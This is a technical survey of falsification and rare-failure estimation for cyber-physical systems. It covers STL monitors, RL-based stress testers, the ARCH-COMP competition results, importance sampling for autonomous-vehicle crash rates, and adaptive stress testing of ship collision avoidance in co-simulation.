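Some requirements need a different kind of monitor, one that keeps track of earlier events. For example, a car that exceeds 50 in the first eight seconds breaks the low-revs requirement only if its engine then stays below 3,000 revolutions until second 30. The monitor has to record whether the car has exceeded 50 and whether the engine has passed 3,000, and it can't report a failure before the 30 seconds are over.

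The timer also records only whether the run has failed, not by how much. A reward equal to the run's robustness would require storing the smallest value so far and the margins of the last three steps, whose deadlines haven't passed. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore translate an STL formula into an automaton with clocks, add its current location and clock readings to the state, and reward the learner for being in the automaton's accepting locations rather than for robustness.

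In one example, an object that leaves a target zone must return within one time unit. Positions near the edge of the zone count as only partly inside, so a small departure is penalized less than a large one. Each possible departure starts a new clock, and the list of clocks could grow forever, so the method limits its length. In simulated control tasks, learners with this memory met the requirements more often than learners that received robustness as their reward and past states as input. The same construction should also suit a testing agent trained to violate a requirement, but the experiment only tested controllers trained to satisfy one.

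### The simulator as one function

Many falsification researchers avoid the question of state. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a simulator is a function M that maps a starting state *x*₀ and a whole input signal *u* to an output signal. The robustness of that output is a single number, so falsification becomes an ordinary optimisation problem in which the search looks for the *x*₀ and *u* that minimise this number and stops once it is negative.

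The tester makes the search finite by describing the signal with a few numbers. If the throttle and brake can each change every five seconds, a 30-second signal consists of twelve numbers. A general-purpose optimiser generates twelve values, runs the simulator, records the robustness and then generates the next twelve.

This approach requires neither access to the simulator's state nor a monitor, because the program evaluates the formula on the finished run. It works for any requirement with a robustness value, however far into the past or future the formula refers. In some tests, the tester has nothing to choose during the run. In the competition's F-16 model, for example, the tester sets only three starting angles of the aircraft. If the start is fixed and the simulator is deterministic, a fixed signal can also produce any run that a policy can, because the policy's actions can be recorded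 and replayed.

The case for choosing inputs step by step is strongest for long runs. The five-car model runs for 100 seconds with two inputs that can change every five seconds, so each run requires 40 input values. Even if each value could only be high or low, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. A policy doesn't grow with the length of the run, because the same network chooses every input. A step-by-step search can also keep a promising start to a run, as the ACAS X search did, and a simulator that can save its state doesn't have to compute that part again.

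Some methods fall between the two approaches, searching the signal in pieces but still treating the simulator as one function. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) divides the run into intervals and the inputs into regions, such as low or high throttle combined with low or high brake. Each branch of its tree picks a region for the next interval, so four regions and six intervals give 4⁶ = 4,096 paths through the tree. A hill-climbing optimiser then looks for the best exact values within the chosen regions and fills in the intervals that the tree hasn't reached.

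Each node stores the lowest robustness found below it, whereas the ACAS X search stored averages. Every trial is a complete run, so the method reuses information about which ways of starting a run are promising but saves no simulation time. The tree is meant to keep the hill-climbing search from getting stuck in a local optimum, and the experiments suggest that it helps most when failures are rare.

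Ernst and Zhang (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, also vary the level of detail. Their "Las Vegas tree search" divides time and input values more and more finely where the problem requires it, guided by chance and earlier results. They report that it consistently beat existing methods on standard benchmarks by a significant margin. Many failures don't require a finely tuned signal, and a search that tries coarse signals early can find those quickly.

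### What the competitions found

Yamagata, Liu and colleagues published a method for falsification with deep reinforcement learning in 2021, but no reinforcement learning tool took part in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). One called CRLFal took part in 2026. Its neural network receives the model's current outputs and chooses the next throttle and brake values. After each step, a monitor examines the run so far and rewards the network according to how much that step contributed to breaking the requirement.

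The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded and the mean number of simulations in the successful trials. Random testing and most of the tools had a limit of 1,500 simulations per trial. CRLFal had a limit of 100, including all its training.

| Requirement | Random testing | FReaK (2025) | ForeSee (2026) | Part-X | CRLFal (2026) | GLLMPro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0 | 10; 4.5 | 8; 473 | 10; 30.5 | 10; 30.7 | 10; 1 |
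| First gear | 10; 20.5 | 10; 17.7 | 10; 34.0 | 10; 13.3 | 10; 40.7 | 10; 36.4 |
| Low revs | 10; 472 | 10; 17.4 | 10; 252 | 10; 308 | 10; 53.3 | 9; 317 |
| Car gap | 0 | 10; 1,350 | 8; 523 | 0 | 8; 43.6 | No result |

CRLFal was tested on 16 of the 29 requirements and succeeded in every trial on 15 of them, compared with 13 for random testing. It needed fewer simulations than random testing on ten of those 13 and more on the other three. Its clearest advantage was on the five-car model, which has the longest runs. On a further requirement for that model, that neighbouring cars keep their distance for 50 seconds, CRLFal succeeded in every trial after about 40 simulations, while random testing succeeded in six trials after about 397. These results support the argument for step-by-step search, but CRLFal's unusual reward may explain part of the gain.

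The network receives only the current outputs, so it has no timer for the gear requirements. It was slower than random testing on the rules for first and third gear and faster on those for second and fourth. These results don't show whether a timer would have helped.

Step-by-step learning had no special advantage on the speed limit. None of 15,000 random runs broke the limit, so fewer than about 0.02% of the allowed signals can break it (with 95% confidence). Part-X, which divides the space of whole signals into promising and unpromising regions, needed as many simulations as CRLFal. FReaK needed far fewer. It fits a simple model to the simulator's behaviour, which turns the implicit transition function into a rough explicit one. It then calculates which reachable run of that model has the lowest robustness and tries the same input on the real simulator. If the requirement holds, FReaK adds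 the new data and fits the model again.

GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a 2025 language model, to propose input signals based on the requirement, the names of the inputs and the robustness of earlier attempts. Its first signal broke the speed limit in all ten trials, probably because GPT-5 had already learned what a throttle does. Another tool, ATheNA, encoded the same knowledge in a hand-written rule to keep the throttle high and the brake low, but its optimiser failed in all ten trials. On the low-revs requirement, where the answer is less obvious, GPT-5 needed over 300 simulations on average.

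These comparisons are rough. Participants ran and tuned their own tools, and results from ten trials can vary a lot by chance. ForeSee, for example, broke the speed limit in five of ten trials in 2025 and eight of ten in 2026. FReaK averaged 1,724 simulations on the 50-second car requirement, above the supposed limit of 1,500. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner in either year, and no tool broke SB2, one of the artificial models, in 2025 or 2026.

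Part-X also estimates what share of all signals would break the requirement, which is useful when a search finds no violation. But its estimates are sometimes wrong. For the second-gear rule, it gives an upper limit of zero, even though it found a violation in every trial. Random testing found one after about 74 runs, which suggests that more than 1% of signals break the rule.

### Planning over partial simulations

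Some testers use path-planning algorithms, which help robots get around obstacles, for falsification. A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT) starts from one state. It repeatedly picks a random point in the state space and grows a branch toward it from the nearest state in the tree, which spreads the tree into unexplored areas. In falsification, each branch is a short simulation under some disturbance, and the program checks the requirement after adding each branch.

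Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, build a different tree. They consider the usual one unsuitable for tasks that a system must eventually complete, because an unfinished run doesn't yet show a failure. A deadline removes much of this difficulty, since a timer can then mark the moment of failure. Each state in their tree is a complete test: the surroundings, the system's whole path through them and everything its sensors recorded. Any requirement on the run, however complicated its timing, becomes a yes-or-no check on such a state. An action changes the surroundings, for example by moving an obstacle, so each step of the search edits the test instead of advancing time.

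After each edit, the program finds the first moment when the sensors would have recorded something different. Everything before that moment stays the same, so the program simulates only the rest. This requires a simulator that can resume from the middle of a run, which the ACAS X testers didn't have.

They tested a car whose neural network steers by laser scans along a winding track, and searched for positions of three obstacles that would make it crash. The 2024 version of the paper reports these averages over 20 trials:

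| Method | Obstacle layouts tested | Calls to the car's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree grown at random, no distance to guide it | 135 | 7,192 |
| RRT, guided by distance to a crash | 89 | 4,524 |

The RRT version made 61% fewer controller calls than random sampling. Most of the reduction came from choosing better tests, which cut the number of layouts by 51%. Reusing partial runs cut the calls per layout by 20%, from about 64 to 51.

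The number of random tests before a first success has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over 20 trials has a standard error of about 22% of the mean. If the other methods vary as much, the RRT version's lead over random sampling in controller calls is about 2.5 standard errors, but its lead over Bayesian optimisation is only 1.7. Elimelech and colleagues also had to adapt Bayesian optimisation to this problem, for example by assigning the three interchangeable obstacles to fixed slots, and they suspect this made it harder for the optimiser to learn.

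## Estimating how often failures happen in road traffic

A search can make a system fail in nearly every run even if the system almost never fails in normal use. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added errors to the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 random runs, the truck never hit the other vehicle. After training, an adaptive stress testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused a collision in about 3% of runs. Because both methods chose the errors, neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash in real traffic.

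Approval decisions often require a failure rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) defines safety as the probability of a dangerous event in natural traffic, so testers can compare a system with human drivers and rank competing designs. In the aviation paper *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimated how often a neural network fails to detect a runway during an approach, to supplement the FAA's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. They point out that estimating the probability also completes the other two tasks, finding failures and identifying the most likely one, because it produces a collection of failures to choose from.

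### What random testing costs

If each run fails with probability *μ*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *μ*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *μ*, a tester therefore needs

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *μ*)

runs without a failure. For one in a million at 95% confidence, this gives about 3 million runs. By the same formula, the truck's 2,000 clean runs show only that its crash rate in that scenario is below about 0.15%.

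*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the same calculation for US road deaths as Koopman and Wagner did for New York's taxis. The US rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

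The argument also assumes that the car and its use don't change, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strictly, the count should restart after every software update.

Simulation avoids the danger of testing on the road, but estimating the rate of a rare failure still takes many runs. If each run fails with probability *μ*, the relative standard error of the failure rate estimated from *N* random runs is √((1 − *μ*)/(*μN*)). In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate that measuring a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes 10¹¹ runs.

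### Drawing failures more often and weighting them back

*Importance sampling* reduces this number. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, which makes dangerous ones more common. Each failure then counts only in proportion to how likely it really was:

*μ̂* = (1/*N*) × the sum of *w*(*τ*) over all failing runs *τ*, with *w*(*τ*) = *p*(*τ*)/*q*(*τ*)

The simulator's transition probabilities appear in both *p*(*τ*) and *q*(*τ*), so they cancel in the weight, leaving the product of *p*(*x* | *s*)/*q*(*x* | *s*) over all steps. A tester can compute this product without knowing the transition function, so the method works with a simulator that exists only as code. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every run that can fail.

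In the braking car, whose sensor misses one reading in ten, the true failure probability is 0.028. If the tester picks each reading by flipping a fair coin, each of the eight crashing runs comes up once in 16 runs on average, because all eight have four readings. The run SMSM has a real probability of 0.0081, so its weight is 16 × 0.0081, or about 0.13. The weight of MMMM is 0.0016. Coin flipping takes about 310 runs to reach a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about 3,500 for random testing. If the sensor misses one reading in 1,000, coin flipping takes about 430 runs and random testing takes 33 million.

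A bad proposal can be worse than random testing. The variance of the estimate is

(1/*N*) × (the sum of *p*(*τ*)²/*q*(*τ*) over all failing runs − *μ*²),

which is large if *q* makes a likely failure rare. Suppose a search has learned that misses cause crashes and now draws a miss 99% of the time. Nearly every run crashes, but usually by MMMM, the least likely way. The three likeliest failures make up 87% of the true probability, yet they appear in only three runs out of 10,000, each with a weight of 83. About three times out of four, a batch of 1,000 runs contains none of them and gives an estimate near 0.004. If one does appear, the estimate jumps to about 0.09. The average over many batches is correct, but a tester who runs one batch will probably get a steady figure that is far too low.

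An agent trained by adaptive stress testing is likely to be a poor proposal because it may settle on a single pattern of failure, as Warner and colleagues found theirs was prone to do.

Long runs make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If *p* exceeds *q* by only 10% at each of 200 steps, the final weight is about 190 million. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that a standard safeguard, limiting the ratio in any single state, doesn't limit the product. They instead smooth the weights while training the proposal.

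### The ideal rule for each step

The best possible proposal draws only failing runs, each in proportion to its real probability. Listing all those runs is hopeless for a large simulator, but the MDP breaks the task into steps. If *v*(*s*) is the probability of failure from state *s*, and disturbance *x* leads to state *s*′, the ideal rule is

*q*\*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′) / *v*(*s*).

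It makes a disturbance more common if the next state is more dangerous than the current one. The values of *v* for the braking car give these probabilities:

| Distance | Previous reading a sighting? | Real chance of a sighting | Ideal chance of a sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 0.9 | 0.0171/0.028 = 0.61 |
| 3 | No | 0.9 | 0.09/0.109 = 0.83 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 0.9 | 0.09/0.19 = 0.47 |
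| 2 | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |

The rule never draws a second consecutive sighting when that would stop the car, so every run ends in a crash. It draws SMSM with probability 0.61 × 1 × 0.47 × 1 = 0.289, which gives a weight of 0.0081/0.289 = 0.028. Every other crash has the same weight, because each step contributes a factor of *v*(*s*)/*v*(*s*′) and the intermediate values cancel when the factors are multiplied. This leaves *v* at the start divided by *v* at the crash. Since *v* is 1 at a crash, the weight equals *v* at the start, and a single run gives the exact answer.

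But the rule requires *v* for every state, including the starting value of 0.028 that the tester is trying to find. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer proved that the rule reproduces the true distribution of failures. They approximated *v* on a grid for a car turning left at a T-junction with one other car. With this approximation, 16.7% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% under random testing.

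A grid for five cars would be far too large, so Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer solved the problem for each pair of cars and trained a neural network to combine the answers. The resulting sampler raised collisions from 0.11% of runs to 22.2%. They allowed only one of the other cars to do something unusual at each step, which cut the possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28. The sampler therefore never produces a crash in which two drivers make a mistake at the same moment, and a failure rate based on it would leave those crashes out. They left estimating the rate to future work.

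### Learning the danger of each state

The program trains the network on batches of runs simulated with the current estimate of *v*. Each visited state gets a score of zero if the run ended safely, and otherwise the product of the weights from that state to the end of the run. The average of these scores is the true *v*, so training moves the network's output towards them. As the estimate improves, the simulations produce more crashes, which give more information for training.

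This cycle can't start until something fails, so Corso, Kim and colleagues first loosen the definition of failure so that a fixed share of each batch always counts, then tighten it. They tested their method on a controller that balances a pendulum against random forces. The pendulum falls about twice in 100,000 runs, to the left or to the right. For continuous forces, a single proposal tended to produce falls to one side only, and its estimate was 51% too low on average. With two proposals, each could cover one side, and the average error shrank to 4%. The method did not work in early trials with many disturbances per step.

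### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known application to traffic. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the car under test and the vehicles around it. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding vehicle takes one of 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side. Models fitted to extensive recordings of real driving in Michigan give the probability of each action in ordinary traffic.

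At each step, a separate measure of danger identifies the most threatening vehicle and its most hostile manoeuvre. The testing agent's neural network sets only the probability that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre. All the other vehicles behave naturally. The weights stay manageable because only a few steps differ from natural traffic.

The reward also differs from that of adaptive stress testing. A run without a crash earns zero, and a run with a crash receives a penalty equal to the product of two weights. One weight compares natural traffic with the policy being trained, and the other compares natural traffic with the policy that collected the data. On average, this penalty equals the part of the estimate's variance that the agent can change. The penalty is therefore largest when a crash is likely in natural traffic but rare under the agent's policy.

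An agent that collected its own training data could avoid the penalty by never causing a crash. Feng and colleagues found that such agents underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the data with a fixed policy that carries out the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time, so the agent couldn't keep crashes out of its training data.

The agent learns nothing from most moments on a motorway. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if no action there changes the expected outcome. The braking car has one such state, one cell from the obstacle with no previous sighting, where a crash is already certain. In traffic, a state is usually uncritical because no other vehicle is close enough to matter. Random noise from millions of these states obscures the training signal from the few critical ones, so "dense" learning drops the uncritical states from the training data and links the critical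 states directly. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the average training signal unchanged and never increases its variance.

In a test on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, dropping uncritical states removed 99.3% of all steps. The dense version, trained on the remaining steps, learned to cause more crashes, while an otherwise identical learner trained on all the data made no progress.

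For the main task, they counted the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
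| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the trained agent also worked on a second driving model without retraining, with about the same speed-up, so several designs can share one training run.

To check the trained agent's weighted estimates, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million runs of natural traffic on the 400-metre motorway. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or about 37 crashes. The agent's estimates agreed with these results, both overall and for each of four types of crash. With only 37 crashes, the natural rate has a standard error of about 16%, so the check is reasonable for the total but weak for the individual types.

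The last two rows report tests in which a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove around an otherwise empty track in Michigan. A simulator sent it the positions of virtual vehicles, and it reacted as if they were there. The speed-up is much larger than in simulation, but these tests used simplified traffic models because the full ones would still have required about 10,000 laps. The crash rates therefore apply to a real car in simplified traffic. The small number of runs is another reason for caution. The 30% margin is calculated from the same weighted runs as the estimate, so the estimate can look precise even if those runs missed a likely type of crash, as with the braking car.

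### Proposals that depend on the state

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, don't estimate *v* at all. Their neural network takes the current state and outputs a normal distribution from which the program draws the next disturbance. The program keeps a set of runs and repeats three steps:

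1. It simulates new runs with the current network.
2. It compares each new run with an old one and replaces the old one with a probability that depends on their weights. Near misses get partial credit, so the process can start before the first failure.
3. It adjusts the network to make the runs in the set more likely.

The final weighted estimate uses all the simulated runs. The table shows the average size of the error after 50,000 runs, as a share of the true failure probability. The cross-entropy method also adapts its proposal to earlier failures but ignores the state.

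| System | Steps per run | Failure probability | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | Corso, Kim and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

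The crossing resembles the one in the earlier stress tests. The new method has the smallest error on all four systems, although its lead over the cross-entropy method on the aircraft problem is well within the variation between the ten trials. The "true" values come from 10 million random runs each. For the pendulum, these runs included about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%, so an error of 6% is as small as this experiment can measure. The method's advantage in the F-16 test is notable because the runs are long and each step has six disturbances. The method learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

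### Newer work

A testing agent often trains against a stand-in for the real system, because runs with the real one are expensive. If the two behave differently, the agent concentrates on the wrong situations. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) update the predicted failure probabilities during the test, using results from the real system. They also draw a fixed share *ε* of starting situations from the natural distribution, whatever the prediction, so no starting situation can have a weight above 1/*ε* (10 if *ε* is 0.1). They say this guarantees that the test covers all failures, but that holds only if testing continues without limit.

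*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents a method that learns which starting positions lead to a collision and samples mainly from those. In a car-following test with a failure probability of 0.00845, the error of its estimate shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut the error about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for random testing. In a drone test, however, the set of starting positions it learned missed some of the failures.

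The same approach also works outside traffic. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. The randomness comes from the model's choice of words, so they build the proposal by altering the model's parameters until the output becomes common. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion.

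### When the traffic model is wrong

All these methods estimate the failure rate under the disturbance model *p*. If *p* is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. For example, if the braking car's sensor misses in bursts, with a 0.4 chance of another miss after each one, the true failure probability is 0.066, but a tester who assumes independent misses will estimate 0.028.

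Rare events are the hardest part of traffic to model because recordings contain so few of them. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the car crashed about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per mile on the 400-metre motorway, a third of the 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ they give for average US drivers. This doesn't mean the car is three times as safe, because the human figure includes bad weather, junctions and pedestrians, while the simulation covers only the manoeuvres of other vehicles on one type of road.

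One approach is to adjust the model until its crash statistics match real ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that even realistic simulated traffic may produce the wrong number of dangerous events. It uses studies of crash causes to set how often simulated drivers make each kind of error, assuming that crashes increase in proportion to errors. That assumption fails when a crash requires more than one error. The braking car crashes only if it misses at least twice, so doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly quadruples its failure probability, from 0.028 to 0.104.

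Warner and colleagues instead use a deliberately pessimistic sensor model. The model's position errors are as large as the truck's sensor specification allows, so they expect any sensor that meets the specification to be at least as safe as the modeled one. They don't have to measure the real sensor, and their results could support approval if the failure rate is acceptable even under this model. But the model draws a new error at each step. A real sensor with smaller errors that all point the same way for several seconds could be more dangerous, because the planner can't average them out.

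A tester can also compute the rate under several models from the same runs, since *p* enters the estimate only through the weights. For the runs drawn by coin flips, changing the model from independent misses to bursts raises the weight of SMMS from 0.13 to 0.35 and the estimated failure probability from 0.028 to 0.066. If both models are plausible, better data on the sensor will narrow that range, but more runs won't.

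## Ship simulators that show only part of their state

A ship's engine, rudder, autopilot and navigation software often come from different companies. To test how they work together before the ship is built, engineers can join the companies' simulation models into one simulator. A company may supply its model only as compiled code, which protects its trade secrets but also hides the model's internal state. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied adaptive stress testing to such a simulator. The system under test is meant to keep one ship, the "own ship", from colliding with others. The testing agent steers two "target ships" and tries to cause a collision, without seeing everything that determines how the own ship will react.

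### Components joined through fixed interfaces

This is *co-simulation*, in which each component calculates its own behaviour and exchanges values with the others only at set times. If **u** lists all the inputs and **y** all the outputs, the exchange at time *t* is **u**(*t*) = *L* **y**(*t*), where the matrix *L* records which output feeds which input. For example, one entry of *L* passes the force from the rudder model to the hull model. The components in this study follow the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), an industry standard, so a tester can swap one component without changing the rest.

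The own ship's autopilot and speed control send their commands to the collision-avoidance component, which passes them on unchanged or, if it detects a threat, replaces them. The component is deliberately simple. It reacts to one target ship at a time, the one with the highest risk score, by halving the throttle and turning right by a fixed angle. Sitorus and colleagues knew that two target ships at once could defeat it. An earlier version of their testing method, with only one target ship, had found near misses but no collisions.

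Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong, in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems*, point out that a co-simulation is never a complete black box, because the tester can see the connections between components and the values that cross them. But the tester usually can't access the components' internal states, and many components can't save and restore their state, although the FMI standard provides for it. Replaying seeds, as the ACAS X testers did, requires controlling every component's random numbers, which Sadjina and colleagues call challenging in practice.

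They also warn that the coupling itself causes errors, since each component uses old values from the others until the next exchange. A search for failures could find one caused by such an error, so a failing run is worth repeating with more frequent exchanges.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Like the braking car's counter, the avoidance system's memory affects what happens next. It matters, for example, whether the system has just reassessed the traffic or is about to. Here the agent can't see that memory, so a plain MDP no longer describes the problem.

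A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP and adds three parts:

- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- *O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′) is the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′.
- *b*₀ is the initial *belief*, which gives the probability of each possible starting state.

The agent can update its belief after every observation. Suppose the own ship has either an avoidance system that turns right or one that turns left, with equal probability. The ship then drifts slightly to the right. This happens in 80% of runs with the right-turning system and, because of the wind, in 20% of runs with the left-turning one. The agent's belief that the ship has the right-turning system rises from 50% to 80%. If the ship drifts right again, and the two drifts are independent given the system,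 the belief rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. An agent that considers only the latest observation stays at 80%.

Calculating a belief exactly requires the transition and observation probabilities, which compiled code doesn't supply. Like Koren and Kochenderfer in their work on cars, Sitorus and colleagues instead use a recurrent neural network. Theirs is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a list of numbers from one decision to the next. At each decision, learned "gates" control how much of the list to keep, what to add and what to use in choosing the action. Training favours memory that helps the agent earn reward, but nothing forces the list to represent correct probabilities.

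### Waypoints chosen at events

The agent observes the own ship's position, heading, forward speed and distance from its planned route, along with its throttle and rudder commands, including those from the avoidance system. It also observes each target ship's speed, and its position and heading relative to the own ship.

In an earlier study of a passenger ferry, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, let the agent set the other vessels' speed and heading every second. Sitorus and colleagues argue that such frequent control can produce jerky, unrealistic movements, with a vessel constantly steering towards its victim. Their target ships start on straight routes, and the agent can add up to five waypoints to each. It makes its first choice after 250 seconds and another whenever a target ship comes within 300 metres of its next waypoint. Each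 choice consists of an angle of up to 30 degrees to either side and the length of the next leg. (As printed, the formula for the new waypoint uses the length of the previous leg instead, so the chosen length would only affect when the ship heads for its destination.)

A run therefore has at most ten decisions. In the traffic cases, the ships come together after 40 to 60 minutes, so choosing an action every second would require thousands of decisions. The time between decisions varies, but with a discount factor of 1 this doesn't affect how much later rewards count.

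The two target ships usually reach their waypoints at different times, but the policy always outputs an angle and a length for both. The observation therefore includes a *mask*, with a 1 for each ship that needs a new waypoint and a 0 for each that doesn't. The simulator ignores the angle and length for a ship marked 0. The policy has to learn what the mask means, and the ignored values still add noise to the training calculation. Leaving them out of that calculation would be more direct.

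### Rewarding collisions and plausible routes

In the reward, *n* is the maximum number of waypoints per ship, here five, and *c* is the number used so far. Distances are measured between a target ship and the own ship, and *D*꜀ is the distance that counts as a collision. The constants *C*₁ to *C*₄ set the weight of each term, and *κ* sets how closely a ship has to aim. All terms except the zero are averages over the two target ships.

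| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The own ship collides, or stays too far off its route for too long | 0 |
| The own ship arrives, or the target ships hit each other | −*C*₁ log(1 + final distance − *D*꜀) |
| At each other decision, for a change of angle | −*C*₂ × (*c*/*n*) × (change / largest possible change)² |
| At each other decision, if an interception is possible | *C*₃ × ((*n* + 1 − *c*)/*n*) × e^(−error in aim/*κ*) |
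| At each other decision, if no interception is possible | −*C*₄ log(1 + closest distance so far − *D*꜀) |

To judge whether an interception is possible, the program assumes that the own ship keeps its course and speed. If **r** is the own ship's initial position relative to the target ship, **v** its velocity and *u* the target ship's speed, they can meet at a time *t* that satisfies |**r** + **v***t*| = *ut*. Suppose the own ship sails north at 3 metres per second, about 6 knots, and the target ship starts 4 kilometres to the east. At 5 metres per second, the target ship can reach the own ship in 1,000 seconds, after sailing 5 kilometres while the own ship sails 3. At 3 metres per second or less, the target ship can never reach it.

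Between a ship's first and fifth waypoints, the weight on aiming falls from 1 to 0.2 and the weight on smoothness rises from 0.2 to 1. The agent can therefore turn towards the own ship early but is penalised more for abrupt changes later.

Sitorus and colleagues derive the smoothness term from a normal distribution, but the distribution's spread cancels out, leaving the simple square in the table. The term therefore doesn't reflect how often real ships turn, and the search doesn't target the most likely failure in the usual sense of adaptive stress testing. The term also penalizes changes in the chosen angle, not the angle itself. As printed, each angle is relative to the previous leg, so choosing 30 degrees five times in a row would turn a ship through 150 degrees with no penalty for the repeated turns.

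The reward also doesn't depend on which vessel is at fault. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022), an earlier ferry study, reports that the ferry's avoidance system wasn't responsible for most of the first collisions found, which led to four revised versions of the search problem. In most of the early failures that Vatle and colleagues found, another vessel also rammed the ferry while it stood still, so they stopped counting such collisions. Even then, some vessels behaved irrationally. One suddenly turned from west to south and hit the ferry seven seconds later.

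### Did memory help?

Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. Two were versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), one with the recurrent network and one without. PPO improves the policy in small, limited steps. The third was soft actor-critic (SAC), also without the recurrent network, which reuses stored experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions. They trained each algorithm five times, for 10 million decisions each time. The score is the share of 100 traffic cases in which the own ship had a collision.

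| Algorithm | Memory | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | Yes | 66.8% | 64% and 69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | No | 65.2% | 58% and 71% | 6.0 days |
| SAC | No | 51.8% | 43% and 57% | 7.1 days |

The two forms of PPO differed by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so these results don't show that memory improved the score. A single training run of each would have led to a different conclusion, because the first runs scored 68% with memory and 58% without. In three of the other four pairs, the version without memory did better. The scores varied less with memory, but five runs are too few to establish that memory reduces the variation. The choice of algorithm made a much larger difference. SAC scored 13 points below PPO without memory, despite making about 40 times as many updates to its network.

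Memory may have made little difference because the observation is already quite informative. For example, it includes the avoidance system's commands, which show when the system is reacting and which way it is turning.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the ship's hidden state from that of missing information about the reward. The reward depends on the number of waypoints used, the previous angle and, when interception is impossible, the closest distance so far. The observation includes none of these values, although the test program has access to them all. An agent with memory can infer some of them, so even a clear advantage for that agent wouldn't have proved that memory revealed the ship's hidden state. A better experiment would give these values to both agents and add a third agent that observes the full state.

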